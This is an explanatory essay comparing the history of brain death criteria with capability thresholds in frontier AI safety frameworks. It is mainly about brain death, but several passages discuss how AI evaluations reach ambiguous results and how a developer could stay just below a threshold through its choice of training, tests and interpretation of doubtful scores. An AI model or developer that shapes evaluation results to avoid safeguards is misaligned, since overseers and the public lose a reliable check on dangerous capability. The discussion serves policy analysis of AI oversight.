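# Bright-line thresholds set by experts: brain death criteria and AI capability thresholds

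## What bright-line thresholds, brain death and AI capability thresholds are

A bright-line threshold is a rule that attaches a definite consequence to a stated condition, with little room for judgement. Examples include the minimum voting age and the blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Both are easy to apply because anyone can check a birth certificate or read a breathalyser. Other matters that need a line come in degrees, or people disagree about what they are, and only specialists can measure them. Governments, hospitals and companies then ask experts where to draw the line.

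Brain death is one case. After a severe head injury, a patient's brain can permanently stop working while a ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs, the heart beats, and the skin stays warm. Doctors have to record the patient as either alive or dead. If they record a death, they can switch off the ventilator, surgeons can remove organs where there is consent, and the heirs can inherit.

The other case is much newer. A company has just trained an AI model and does not know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The model passes most of the quick biology tests the company can run, but building a working weapon takes more than a good knowledge of biology. The company has published a policy that sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will put stronger safeguards in place. Its staff now have to decide whether the model has reached that level.

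### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law is given its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard required after the driver has acted.

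A rule usually takes more work to create than a standard, because somebody has to decide the right speed in advance. A standard usually takes more work to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and every court has to decide afresh. Suppose a rule takes R units of work to draw up and r each time anyone applies it, while a standard takes S and s, with R > S and s > r. The rule takes less work overall once the number of applications exceeds (R − S)/(s − r), so rules suit questions that come up often and in much the same form. Kaplow argues that people are also more likely to comply with a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

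Kaplow separates simplicity from the choice between rules and standards, because critics often blame rules in general for the faults of simple rules. A rule can be very complicated, as most tax codes are, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. In these terms, a bright line is a simple rule.

Hospitals have to determine death often, and the human body does not change from year to year, so a rule makes sense. The case for a rule is less clear for the most advanced AI models, because only a handful of developers release them and their abilities keep changing. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered the same choice for AI regulation in *From Principles to Rules*, calling standards "principles". They recommended that policymakers start mostly with broad principles under close oversight and move towards specific rules over time, because regulators understood the risks poorly, many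 safety practices were still new, and regulators were better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They added that anyone who rejects those assumptions may have reason to want more rules from the start.

### What a bright line gains and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of a bright line is predictability. *The Determination of Death* (1986), a report by the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, an advisory body set up by the governor, describes the "anguishing uncertainty" that came from having no settled criterion. Doctors did not know when a patient became a corpse, and families did not know whether they were caring for someone or mourning. In a New Jersey case that the Task Force cites, doctors told a couple that their child was brain dead and asked for the organs. The parents refused and wanted the body for burial. The hospital then said it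 could not stop the ventilator without a court order, which seems inconsistent, since the doctors had already treated the child as dead when they asked for the organs.

A settled line also saves time, but only if the people who apply it are willing to rely on it. New York's highest court accepted brain death as legal death in 1984. A Long Island hospital that feared liability later still refused a family's request to stop ventilating a man whom doctors had declared brain dead. Another court had to rule in January 1985 that the hospital didn't need a court order to stop.

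A fixed criterion also protects the people applying it from pressure in individual cases. A doctor who uses one does not have to decide anew for each patient how much brain function is enough while a family grieves and a transplant team waits. Safety staff at an AI company face similar pressure from a launch date. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, wrote that it had hoped its own policy would compel staff to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It reports that this partly worked, and that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

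Bright-line thresholds can give the wrong result in cases near the line, because a simple condition never exactly matches the thing people care about. A voting age of eighteen excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote more thoughtfully than their parents. Similarly, a model might fall just short of a stated ability and still be dangerous when used by someone who supplies the missing part. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) discusses how rules leave out the details of a case and suggests, as one way to ease the problem, giving officials and citizens some legitimate room to soften them. This helps in unusual cases but gives up some of the protection from pressure, since people then have a reason to lobby whoever can soften the rule.

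A line can be arbitrary even where nobody disputes the result. A death certificate needs a time of death, but the Task Force conceded that any particular moment chosen for brain death is "somewhat arbitrary", because the tests do not usually end at the moment when the brain stops functioning. Since nobody could identify that moment precisely, uniformity mattered more, and the Task Force recommended that doctors throughout the state record the time at which they confirm the loss of brain function.

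Bright lines also give people a reason to stop just short of them. If certain duties begin at fifty employees, a firm with forty-nine will hesitate to hire another. A dying patient cannot do this, though the people caring for the patient do choose when to test. An AI developer has more room to stay below a threshold, because it decides how to train the model, which tests to run and how to interpret a doubtful score. Schuett and colleagues also warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and can encourage a box-ticking attitude, in which a company meets the letter of a requirement but loses sight of the danger it was meant to address.

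### How ventilators separated heartbeat from brain function

For most of history, the heart, lungs and brain failed within minutes of one another. When the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and drives breathing, stopped working, breathing stopped and the heart soon failed from lack of oxygen. When the heart stopped first, the brain lost its blood supply and died. A doctor could therefore pronounce death from the missing pulse and breath without asking which loss mattered. The ventilator changed this by supplying oxygen without any signal from the brainstem, which allows the heart to keep beating because it generates its own beat. The Task Force noted that this could usually maintain a brain-dead patient's circulation for about two to ten days, though some later cases lasted far longer. During that time the patient's chest moves, and the body stays warm and keeps its normal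 skin colour. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat irreversible loss of brain function as death in its own right.

In *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, a commentary on a 1981 report by a US presidential commission, the neurologist James Bernat and his philosophical collaborators Culver and Gert consider whether this changed the meaning of death or only exposed a vagueness in it. They borrow a puzzle from William James. A hunter walks all the way around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Has the hunter gone around the squirrel? The hunter has in the sense of having been north, west, south and east of it, but not in the sense of having been behind it. The phrase "going around" always had these two senses, but nobody had noticed because they usually coincide.

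Bernat and colleagues saw death as a similar case, with one difference. James saw no reason to prefer either sense of "going around", but they hold that the end of the organism as a whole is far closer to what people have always meant by death than the end of heartbeat and breathing is. They concede in their article that most laypeople at the time still believed that the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing determines death. Those people may have been mistaking a sign of death for death itself, as the three writers think. But an appeal to what people have always meant is weaker when most of them would not describe death that way.

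### Concept, criterion and test

Much of the argument about brain death becomes easier to follow once three questions come apart. The Task Force, drawing on work from the 1970s, put them roughly as follows. What is so essential to human life that a person who has lost it is dead? What bodily condition should the law and the medical profession treat as establishing that loss? And what procedures show that the condition is present? The first question asks for a concept, the second for a criterion and the third for tests. (Older writings often call the middle level a "standard", which invites confusion with the lawyers' standard, the open-ended alternative to a rule.)

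Bernat and colleagues define death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. Their criterion for death is the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem. The tests are bedside examinations, such as looking for any response, shining a light into the pupils and checking for any attempt to breathe.

Bernat and colleagues set different requirements for a criterion of death and a test for it. A criterion must be both necessary and sufficient, so that everyone who meets it is dead and everyone who does not is alive. A test only has to be good evidence. Being flattened by a steamroller is good evidence of death, but it is not a criterion, because most dead people have not been flattened. Bernat and colleagues think that the loss of heartbeat and breathing is also a test rather than a criterion. Losing *spontaneous* heartbeat and breathing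 is not sufficient, because a man in an iron lung with a pacemaker has lost both, and nobody would call him dead while he is talking. Losing heartbeat and breathing even with machines is sufficient but not necessary, because a brain-dead patient on a ventilator still has both and is dead. The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. The second half assumes that the brain-dead patient is dead, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

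Changing the concept of death, the top level, changes the levels below it. Some philosophers hold that consciousness or personhood is what matters in a human life. On that concept, the right criterion is the permanent loss of the higher brain, and a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who breathes unaided but will never again be aware of anything, is already dead. The Task Force rejected this view because there was no consensus for it and because it would bring judgements about the quality of a life into the finding of death, with alarming implications for people with severe mental disabilities. Bernat and colleagues object that death is a biological idea that applies to dogs as well as people. They also ask how much damage to the higher brain would be enough, and doubt that anyone could give strict criteria for losing something as vague as personhood. This last objection is partly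 practical, since a concept could be correct and still be a poor basis for drawing a line.

The three levels need not be equally rigid. The Task Force wanted the criterion in a binding state regulation and the tests in an advisory memorandum, because research was constantly refining the tests. The legal line would be bright, but doctors would still use judgement about how to tell which side of it a patient was on.

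### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models links capability thresholds to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the central device as the if-then commitment, under which specific responses follow if a model reaches a level of ability fixed in advance. Anthropic wrote its first such policy in September 2023. It committed the company, for example, to stricter protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the model could help create dangerous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, but not all developers' policies have the same parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates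 AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The policies also keep changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Other dangerous industries often set limits on risk itself. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold instead limits what a model can do, and the resulting harm also depends on who tries to misuse the model and what defences they meet.

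The three levels from the debate on death fit AI thresholds reasonably well. The concept is something like an intolerable danger of severe harm. The criterion is the stated ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The tests are sets of questions, practical exercises and trials with human volunteers. Anthropic ran into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity" with its tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several other developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings,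 or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

### Why brain death is a useful comparison

In both cases, experts set a threshold that other people had to live by. Doctors proposed the criterion for brain death, which affected patients, families, courts and people waiting for organs. AI developers have mostly written their own thresholds, which affect everyone a dangerous model could harm. In either case, outsiders can do little to check the experts' finding. A family at the bedside sees the patient's chest rising and falling and has to take the doctors' word that the brain is dead. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI companies often rely on their own internal tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

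The comparison between the two thresholds has limits. Brain death marks a permanent loss in a human body, and human bodies stay much the same, whereas an AI capability threshold marks a gain in a technology that changes from month to month. A developer also has a commercial interest in whether its model has crossed the threshold, which has no close counterpart in most brain death cases. But brain death has a much longer record. It has been in use since 1968, long enough to produce statutes, lawsuits, surveys of hospital practice and at least one serious attempt to rewrite the legal definition, while the first frontier safety frameworks date only from 2023.

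## How the Harvard committee set its criteria in 1968

### What doctors already knew about the condition

The French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described the condition in 1959, nine years before the Harvard committee did. Their paper covered 23 patients who had lost consciousness, brainstem reflexes and breathing, according to a review by the neurologist Wijdicks. The patients' electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, were also flat. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* recounts that Mollaret and Goulon thought about the state for four years before naming it *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma". All of the patients' hearts stopped within days, but the doctors hesitated to call them dead before then. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) quotes them asking whether doctors were entitled to end treatment on the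 basis of "criteria that pretend to know the boundary between life and death".

Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had been less hesitant. In 1954 he examined a comatose patient with a massive brain haemorrhage who had no reflexes, no breathing and no activity on the EEG, but whose heart was still beating. Schwab and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead and turned off the respirator. In 1963 he proposed three signs for such cases: fixed, dilated pupils with no reflexes or spontaneous movement; no breathing; and a flat EEG. By 1968 he could report on 90 patients who had shown all three. None survived, and the autopsies showed extensive dead tissue in the brain.

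The autopsies are better evidence than the survival figure, since nobody in this state survives for long once doctors turn off the respirator, as Schwab had done in 1954. Together they give good grounds for thinking that a patient with the three signs will not recover. They cannot show whether the patient was already dead when the signs appeared or died later, when the heart stopped, a question the Harvard committee would argue about.

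Guy Alexandre, a Belgian surgeon, had already used similar criteria. At a 1966 symposium on transplantation in London, he described five conditions under which he had declared patients dead and taken their organs. Four resembled Schwab's signs, and the other was falling blood pressure that took more and more drugs to maintain. Some doctors admired his boldness, while others thought the practice ethically suspect. The Harvard committee later left out the blood-pressure condition, so its criteria also covered patients whose circulation was stable.

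### How Beecher got his committee

The committee was the idea of Henry Beecher, who headed anaesthesiology at Massachusetts General Hospital. In 1966 he published an exposé of twenty-two experiments on people who knew too little about the risks or did not know they were research subjects, as Palmieri recounts in *Treating the Body as a Thing*. In September 1967 he wrote to Robert Ebert, the dean of Harvard Medical School, to request a meeting about the "ethical problems created by the hopelessly unconscious patient". He wrote that attempts at resuscitation sometimes rescued only a "decerebrated individual" and that the number of these patients was increasing.

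Beecher sent this letter three months before Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town. But transplantation was part of the discussion from early on. Joseph Murray, who had performed the first successful kidney transplant, came to the meeting and supported a new definition of death. Ebert sent out invitations to a special committee in January 1968.

The committee had thirteen members, all from Harvard, and Beecher chaired it. The others were Murray, three neurologists (Schwab, Raymond Adams and Derek Denny-Brown), a neurosurgeon, a kidney specialist, a physiologist, a neuroscientist, a professor of public health, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. Ten of the thirteen had medical degrees.

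The committee's mix of professions was narrower in practice than its membership list suggests. *Toward Defining Death*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, describes poorly attended meetings and a report that came from Beecher's drafts rather than long discussion. Everett Mendelsohn, the historian, joined after Beecher saw him at a conference. Ralph Potter, the theologian, joined because the first person Ebert approached had recommended him. The article has a mocking tone, but its account of the drafting fits the letters De Georgia quotes, in which members react to Beecher's text. Potter also thought the committee had left out important questions, and planned to say so in a law review that September.

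### The four criteria and their numbers

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, the Harvard Medical School committee's report, appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 5 August 1968. The committee started from Schwab's three signs. Adams argued that unresponsiveness was the central feature of the condition, and the committee put it first among its criteria.

1. The patient is unaware of anything and responds to nothing. Even intense pain produces no groan, no withdrawal of a limb and no quickening of the breath.
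2. The patient does not move or breathe unaided. Doctors watch for at least an hour. If the patient is on a respirator, they turn it off for three minutes and look for any effort to breathe. The carbon dioxide level must be normal at the start, and the patient must have breathed room air for at least ten minutes beforehand.
3. The patient has no reflexes. The pupils are wide and do not react to bright light. The eyes do not move when a doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ears, and the patient does not blink or swallow. As a rule, tapping the tendons has no effect.
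4. The EEG is flat. The committee thought at least ten minutes of recording desirable and twenty better.

Doctors then had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2 °C and drugs that depress the nervous system, such as barbiturates, because either can make a living brain look dead.

The committee explained some of these precautions well. It wanted one EEG channel to record the heartbeat and another to record from the back of the hand, so that staff would not mistake electrical interference for brain activity. But it did not justify any of its numbers, such as three minutes off the respirator or ten minutes of EEG. It wrote that repeated examinations would provide evidence that the loss was irreversible, which is a reason to wait but does not explain why the wait should be 24 hours and not 12 or 48. The temperature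 limit of 90 °F is a round figure, so it looks like the committee chose it by judgement.

The report's only reference is to a 1957 address by Pope Pius XII on prolonging life. The committee did not cite Schwab's 90 patients, although Schwab was a member. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* points out that the committee asserted the validity of its criteria without offering evidence. The criteria's numbers may well have rested on sound clinical experience, given who served on the committee, but a doctor who read the report could not tell which numbers had a safety margin.

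At least one of the exclusions later proved important. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health followed 187 patients who were in a coma, could not breathe and had a flat EEG. Of these, 185 died when their hearts stopped. The two survivors had taken drugs, and their pupils still reacted to light. Either fact would have kept them from meeting the Harvard criteria.

The criteria were also less precise than these figures suggest. The committee called the EEG confirmatory and wanted doctors to use it "when available", so it is unclear whether a flat EEG was required. It listed absent tendon reflexes under the third criterion, but wrote in its summary that damage to the spinal cord, which controls those reflexes, was "less constant". A doctor would not have known whether a patient who met every other condition but still had a knee jerk qualified.

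Even the 24-hour rule began to soften almost at once. Time reported that August that William Sweet, the committee's neurosurgeon, thought the brain damage from a massive head wound would outweigh other considerations, so a doctor might decide well before the 24 hours were up that there was no hope. His point was medically reasonable, since the delay mattered most for patients who might have taken barbiturates. But the printed rule was that the tests "shall be repeated," with no exception for head wounds.

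### Whether irreversible coma was death or only predicted it

While the committee worked on the signs, its members disagreed about what the signs meant. In a comment on an early draft, Beecher wrote that the definition would let doctors withdraw treatment, with "death to follow", which implies that the patient is still alive when the respirator stops. But he also thought that death could coincide with brain death, while the heart was still beating.

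Schwab had pronounced a patient dead on these grounds in 1954, but he now said in a talk that doctors for the time being had to define death as the end of the heartbeat, and that any new definition would need acceptance from lawyers, medical examiners and the public. He advised Beecher, "Do not attempt to redefine death", and wanted the committee only to agree on what irreversible coma was. Murray wanted to redefine death. He went through his copy of the draft crossing out "irreversible coma" and writing in "death".

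Beecher seemed to favor caution. In his own article, published in June 1968, he wrote that the experts differed so much that any "updating" of the moment of death would be "a legal impossibility at present". De Georgia concludes that caution prevailed and that the committee left the central point vague. The title of the committee's report supports this, since it refers to a definition of irreversible coma and mentions brain death only in the subtitle.

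The body of the report is much less cautious than its title. In the first sentence, the committee said it would define irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". It told doctors to declare death first and then turn off the respirator. The committee took Schwab's advice on the title but followed Murray in the instructions, which are what doctors act on at the bedside.

The committee never gave an argument that a person with a dead brain is dead. It wrote that an organ which has stopped working for good is "for all practical purposes dead", but this is also true of a kidney, and a person with dead kidneys can be alive on dialysis. The argument would have to explain why the brain is different. In the terms that later writers introduced, the committee gave detailed tests and a criterion but no concept of death. Robert Truog, a Harvard ethicist and intensive care doctor, makes a similar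 point in the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018). He thinks the committee was confident that it could identify patients who would never wake up, but only tentative in suggesting that they were dead.

Beecher later defended setting criteria without a definition of death, because he thought the definition was a matter for philosophers and theologians, while the criteria were a technical problem that doctors could solve separately. In 1970 he remarked that "only a very bold man" would attempt to define death (quoted in Clinton, 2025, *Defining Death Anew*). The philosopher Richard Roelofs drew a related distinction between asking whether brain death really is a form of death, as squares are a form of rectangle, and asking whether to treat it as death. He thought society could answer the second question without settling the first.

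This may be right for some purposes, such as deciding when to stop the ventilator. It is harder to accept for all purposes, because many people think surgeons may take a heart only from someone who really is dead. They need a reason to believe the patient is dead, and a decision to treat the patient as dead doesn't give them one.

### "Solely a medical issue"

The committee recommended that judging whether a patient meets the criteria should be "solely a medical issue". Read narrowly, this is hard to fault, since a judge cannot examine pupils or interpret an EEG, and the committee thought it "unsound and undesirable" to force the family to decide about the respirator. It wanted the doctor in charge to consult at least one other doctor directly involved in the case, and to exclude from the decision anyone who would take part in a later transplant.

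But choosing the criteria was different from applying them. The committee acknowledged "moral, ethical, religious, and legal issues" at the start of its report, and if the criteria decide which patients count as dead, adopting them settles some of those issues. Giacomini's *A change of heart and a change of mind* (1997), a study based partly on the committee's files, found that medical researchers had disputed and negotiated many features of brain death during the 1960s. Giacomini argues that the committee turned brain death into a technical "fact" and its definition into an exercise for medical theorists, with the support of its members from ethics and the humanities. According to the Crimson, Potter planned at the time to write that the report moved death from something people grasp by intuition to a matter of "sharply calibrated expertise".

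The committee wrote that "no statutory change in the law should be necessary" because American courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it. If doctors adopted new criteria, the courts would follow. Legislation would be necessary only if the subject caused great controversy and doctors could not agree.

This argument is coherent, but the court cases in the report do not fit it well. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of a couple named Smith who had been in a car accident. The husband died at the scene, and the wife died in hospital after seventeen days in a coma. Someone with an interest in the estate argued that both had died in the accident, since neither regained consciousness, and offered to prove it with modern medical science. The court refused to hear the evidence. It used a law dictionary's definition of death, which required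 the circulation to stop, and declared that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

The committee could reply that the judges were only relying on what they believed all doctors thought, and would change their minds when doctors did. Perhaps they would have, but doctors could not safely count on that in a court that would not listen to medical evidence. The committee seems to have recognized this risk. It advised declaring death before turning off the respirator partly for legal protection, because otherwise doctors would be turning it off on a person who was "still alive" under a strict application of the law. This advice makes sense only if the law had not yet accepted the new criteria.

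Beecher continued to oppose statutes because he thought medicine was changing too quickly for "new and potentially restrictive laws". The legal scholar Don Harper Mills answered that doctors could not assume the courts would accept a medical consensus. That consensus was also incomplete, since 15 per cent of the more than 400 neurologists surveyed after the report came out still insisted on the traditional heart-and-lung definition. The committee had said that no statute should be needed, but Kansas passed the first one within two years, in 1970.

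### The Declaration of Sydney

On the day the Harvard report appeared, the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, announced its own statement at a meeting in Australia. The *Declaration of Sydney* (1968) is about a page long and contains no numbers. It describes death as a gradual process in which different tissues fail at different speeds. But the clinical concern is "the fate of a person", not the state of isolated cells, so doctors need to be certain that the process has become irreversible. They should reach that certainty by clinical judgement, with aids such as the EEG if necessary. The association held that no single technological criterion was satisfactory and that no machine could replace the doctor's overall judgement. Where a transplant was planned, two or more doctors not involved in it had to decide whether the patient was dead.

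In the lawyers' terms, the Harvard committee had written something close to a rule. The World Medical Association had written a standard, which was probably all its members could agree on. Time reported that 212 members from 28 nations debated the text, could not settle on a precise definition of death and adopted the declaration as a tentative guideline. The magazine nevertheless called the two documents "remarkably similar" and presented a list of four criteria as a virtually worldwide consensus, though the list closely matches Harvard's and does not appear in the declaration.

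Machado, Korein and colleagues (2007), in *The Declaration of Sydney on human death*, argue that the Harvard report overshadowed the declaration because it offered a practical description of the condition and a way to diagnose it. They think the declaration deserves more credit for addressing the conceptual question, and De Georgia agrees that it went further than Harvard on this. The declaration separated the death of cells from the death of a person, which the Harvard committee had not done. But it did not say what a person has to lose to die, so a doctor could accept it and still wait for the heart to stop before declaring death.

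The declaration later moved towards a definite criterion. The World Medical Association (1983) kept the passage about cells and persons in its first amendment. The association's *Declaration of Sydney on the Determination of Death* (2006) instead allows doctors to determine death from the irreversible loss of either all brain functions or circulation and breathing. The current text (World Medical Association, 2016), which the association reaffirmed in April 2026, keeps both options and requires only one doctor independent of the transplant, where the 1968 text required at least two.

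### Hans Jonas's objection

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, criticised the Harvard report within weeks. He had agreed to speak at a September 1968 conference on human experimentation, which Beecher attended, and he published his essay the following spring.

The Harvard committee gave two reasons for a new criterion: the burden that hopeless patients placed on families and hospitals, and controversy over obtaining organs. Jonas had no objection to turning off the respirator, but he replied that the first problem needed no new definition, because doctors may stop extraordinary treatment of a living patient when it can do no good. *Peripheralized in America* (LaFleur 2010) reports that he cited the Catholic Church's position on this and called it "for once eminently reasonable".

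The committee's only reference, an address by Pius XII, supports Jonas here because it gives a reason to let the patient die but no reason to think the patient is already dead. The Pope said that doctors need not continue extraordinary measures indefinitely in hopeless cases, and that it was not for the Church to determine the moment of death.

Jonas thought the danger lay in what else a declaration of death would permit. Once a patient was officially dead, doctors could keep the respirator running and remove organs from a body with a beating heart, which people would previously have called "vivisection". The Harvard committee had told doctors to turn the respirator off after declaring death, so its instructions did not explicitly include the use Jonas described. But that use followed naturally from the second of the committee's two reasons, and Beecher had argued publicly that society could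 "ill afford" to discard the organs of hopelessly unconscious patients.

Jonas also thought that nobody knew exactly where life ended, and that "a definition cannot substitute for knowledge". Given that doubt, he wrote, the only course was to "lean over backward toward the side of possible life". The argument depends on whether it is worse to mistake a dead patient for a living one, which may lose organs that could have saved someone else, or a living patient for a dead one, which may kill that patient on the operating table. Beecher gave great weight to the first mistake and wrote of curable patients "sacrificed" to hopeless ones. Jonas held that a helpless patient was owed complete protection, whatever the benefit to others, and that medical progress was an "optional goal".

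Jonas's last objection was that brain death revived the old split between soul and body, with the brain in place of the soul. He thought a living body belonged to the person even when the brain no longer worked. Bernat and colleagues later gave a definition that partly meets this objection because, like Jonas, they treat death as the end of the whole organism rather than the departure of a mind. They disagree with Jonas about whether an organism has ended when its brain has failed and a machine keeps the rest of the body working.

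Clinton's history suggests a practical answer to the claim that no new definition was needed. In the late 1960s doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a respirator, and the leading American case on withdrawing treatment was not decided until 1976. A doctor who followed Jonas's advice in 1968 might have worried about being charged with homicide. This explains why the committee wanted a declaration of death, but the argument depends on the law at the time, and it became much weaker once courts allowed families to refuse treatment.

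De Georgia objects to the suspicion about motives, arguing that the idea of brain death did not begin as a way to get organs. Schwab had pronounced a patient dead in 1954, the year of the first successful kidney transplant and well before surgeons were looking for donors with beating hearts. This is a fair correction, but it does not answer Jonas's main point, which was about what doctors could do with the new definition, whatever the committee's motives.

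LaFleur complains that most American doctors and bioethicists ignored Jonas. Truog does not mention Jonas in the Gazette interview, but he comes closer than most to answering him. He grants that brain death is not necessarily biological death, but still thinks it a reasonable place to draw the line, because the patient will never regain consciousness, the family can begin to mourn, and the organs can save other people. On this view, the line is a moral judgement that society can defend openly. Jonas would have rejected that judgement, but he could no longer have complained that it was presented as a discovery about the body.

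## How brain death became a legal definition in the United States

The Harvard committee had expected courts to defer to doctors, but doctors in Kansas did not want to wait. In 1967 the Kansas Supreme Court had repeated the common-law test, under which a person was alive until all vital functions stopped, even those a machine kept going. By that test, a surgeon who removed a beating heart was operating on a living patient. According to Clinton, the transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center asked for a statute, and Loren Taylor, who drafted it, argued that doctors needed legal protection. The legislature passed it in 1970 with little debate.

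In May 1968, three months before the Harvard report, a team led by Richard Lower at the Medical College of Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. Tucker had been in the hospital for about twenty hours. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they removed his organs, because his brain had stopped working. No American court had accepted this argument before. The case never reached an appeal court, so the outcome did not bind any other judge.

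Congress later asked the President's Commission, a medical ethics body chaired by the lawyer Morris Abram, whether the country needed a uniform definition of death. Its report, *Defining Death* (1981), gave several reasons for preferring statutes to court rulings. Judges can rule only when someone brings a case, and only a state's highest court can bind all the other courts in that state. Even that court's ruling may be narrow. Some courts had accepted brain death only for criminal cases, so in theory a patient could be considered dead in a murder trial but alive in a later dispute over the will. The Commission also imagined a patient whose legal status changed from alive to dead when the ambulance crossed a state border.

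The Commission disagreed with the Harvard committee about who should define death. It saw applying an agreed standard as a technical job for doctors, but thought society as a whole had to judge whether the standard fitted its values. Legislatures, unlike courts, could hold public hearings on that question.

### Competing models

By the end of 1980, twenty-six states had a statute on death, and the wording varied widely. The Kansas law had two long definitions, one based on the heart and lungs and the other on the brain, with no explanation of how they were related. It also mentioned transplants, so Kansas could appear to have one definition of death for most people and a more lenient one for organ donors.

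Connecticut's legislature had put brain death into its organ donation law, which covered only transplants. In February 1981, doctors there found that a patient named Melanie Bacchiochi had lost all brain function. Her doctor would not turn off the respirator because she was not a donor. A Connecticut medical journal described the result as "Dead for transplantation, but not dead otherwise!" A judge declined to change the common law officially, but informally assured the doctors that they would not be liable.

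In 1972, the legal scholar Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass published a model text for legislatures to copy. The American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to adopt, each wrote their own.

| Text | Grounds for declaring death | Medical standards the doctor must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas statute (1970) | Heart and lungs, or brain, in separate definitions | "ordinary" |
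| Capron and Kass (1972) | Heart and lungs; brain if machines make that test impossible | "ordinary" |
| American Bar Association (1975) | Brain only | "usual and customary" |
| Uniform Law Commission (1978) | Brain only, with the brainstem named | "reasonable" |
| American Medical Association (1979) | Heart and lungs, or brain | "accepted" |

Seven states used versions of the Capron and Kass text and five used versions of the Bar Association's. Nevada copied the Uniform Law Commission's word for word. No state adopted the American Medical Association's, which had long provisions shielding doctors from liability. The Bar Association's text was short, but it left out heart and lung function, which doctors use to recognise most deaths. California filled the gap by also allowing "other usual and customary procedures", without specifying them.

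The sponsors criticised one another's wording, and legislators who could not tell why the differences mattered became wary of all the model statutes. Yet the sponsors had "no essential disagreement on policy", according to the Uniform Law Commission's introductory note to the final Act, reprinted in *Legal Definitions of Death*.

In May 1980 Capron, who had become executive director of the President's Commission, met representatives of the three organisations. They compared the models and agreed on a new text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA). By February 1981 all three had approved it in place of their own. Under the Act, an individual who meets either of two criteria is dead:

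1. for the heart and lungs, "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions";
2. for the brain, "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, whoever determines a death must do so "in accordance with accepted medical standards". Under another clause, courts must read the Act in a way that keeps the law uniform among the states that adopt it. Clinton counts thirty-seven states where the Act is now law, and the rest have accepted something close to it by statute or court decision.

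### What each phrase settled

The Act sets criteria for death but does not define the concept of death or specify tests for it. The President's Commission thought that a statute about the concept would lead down "arcane philosophical paths" and that any agreement on tests would soon be out of date. It expected the criteria, which are more specific than a concept but more general than tests, to last.

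Putting the heart and lung criterion first kept the law familiar. In four acute hospitals the Commission surveyed, only about 8 per cent of patients who died could have met the brain criterion before their hearts stopped. A doctor who finds that an elderly patient has died overnight does not have to examine the brain. But joining the two criteria with "or" leaves unexplained why either loss amounts to death and what connects them.

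The drafters also left out a useful word, "spontaneous", which the 1972 text by Capron and Kass applied to breathing and circulation. Without it, it is unclear whether a patient whose heart beats only because of a pacemaker has lost circulation under the Act. Bernat and colleagues complained that the Commission never explained the phrase. The Commission did explain it partially in its report, where it noted in passing that breathing and blood flow must have stopped and "cannot be restored or replaced". On that reading, the patient with the pacemaker is alive. But that explanation is not in the Act that the state legislatures enacted.

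The word "irreversible" settled a dispute with Paul Byrne and two other critics of brain death, who had argued in 1979 that nobody could be sure a brain would never work again until it was physically destroyed. The Commission replied that doctors do not wait for the heart to be destroyed before declaring death either. It accepted that the meaning of "irreversible" would change with medicine, since a modern hospital could have revived many of the people whom doctors had declared dead of heart failure fifty years earlier. The statute can therefore come to cover fewer people without being amended, which seems sensible for a law meant to last. But it is unclear whether the statute covers a patient whose heart could be restarted only at a better-equipped hospital fifty miles away.

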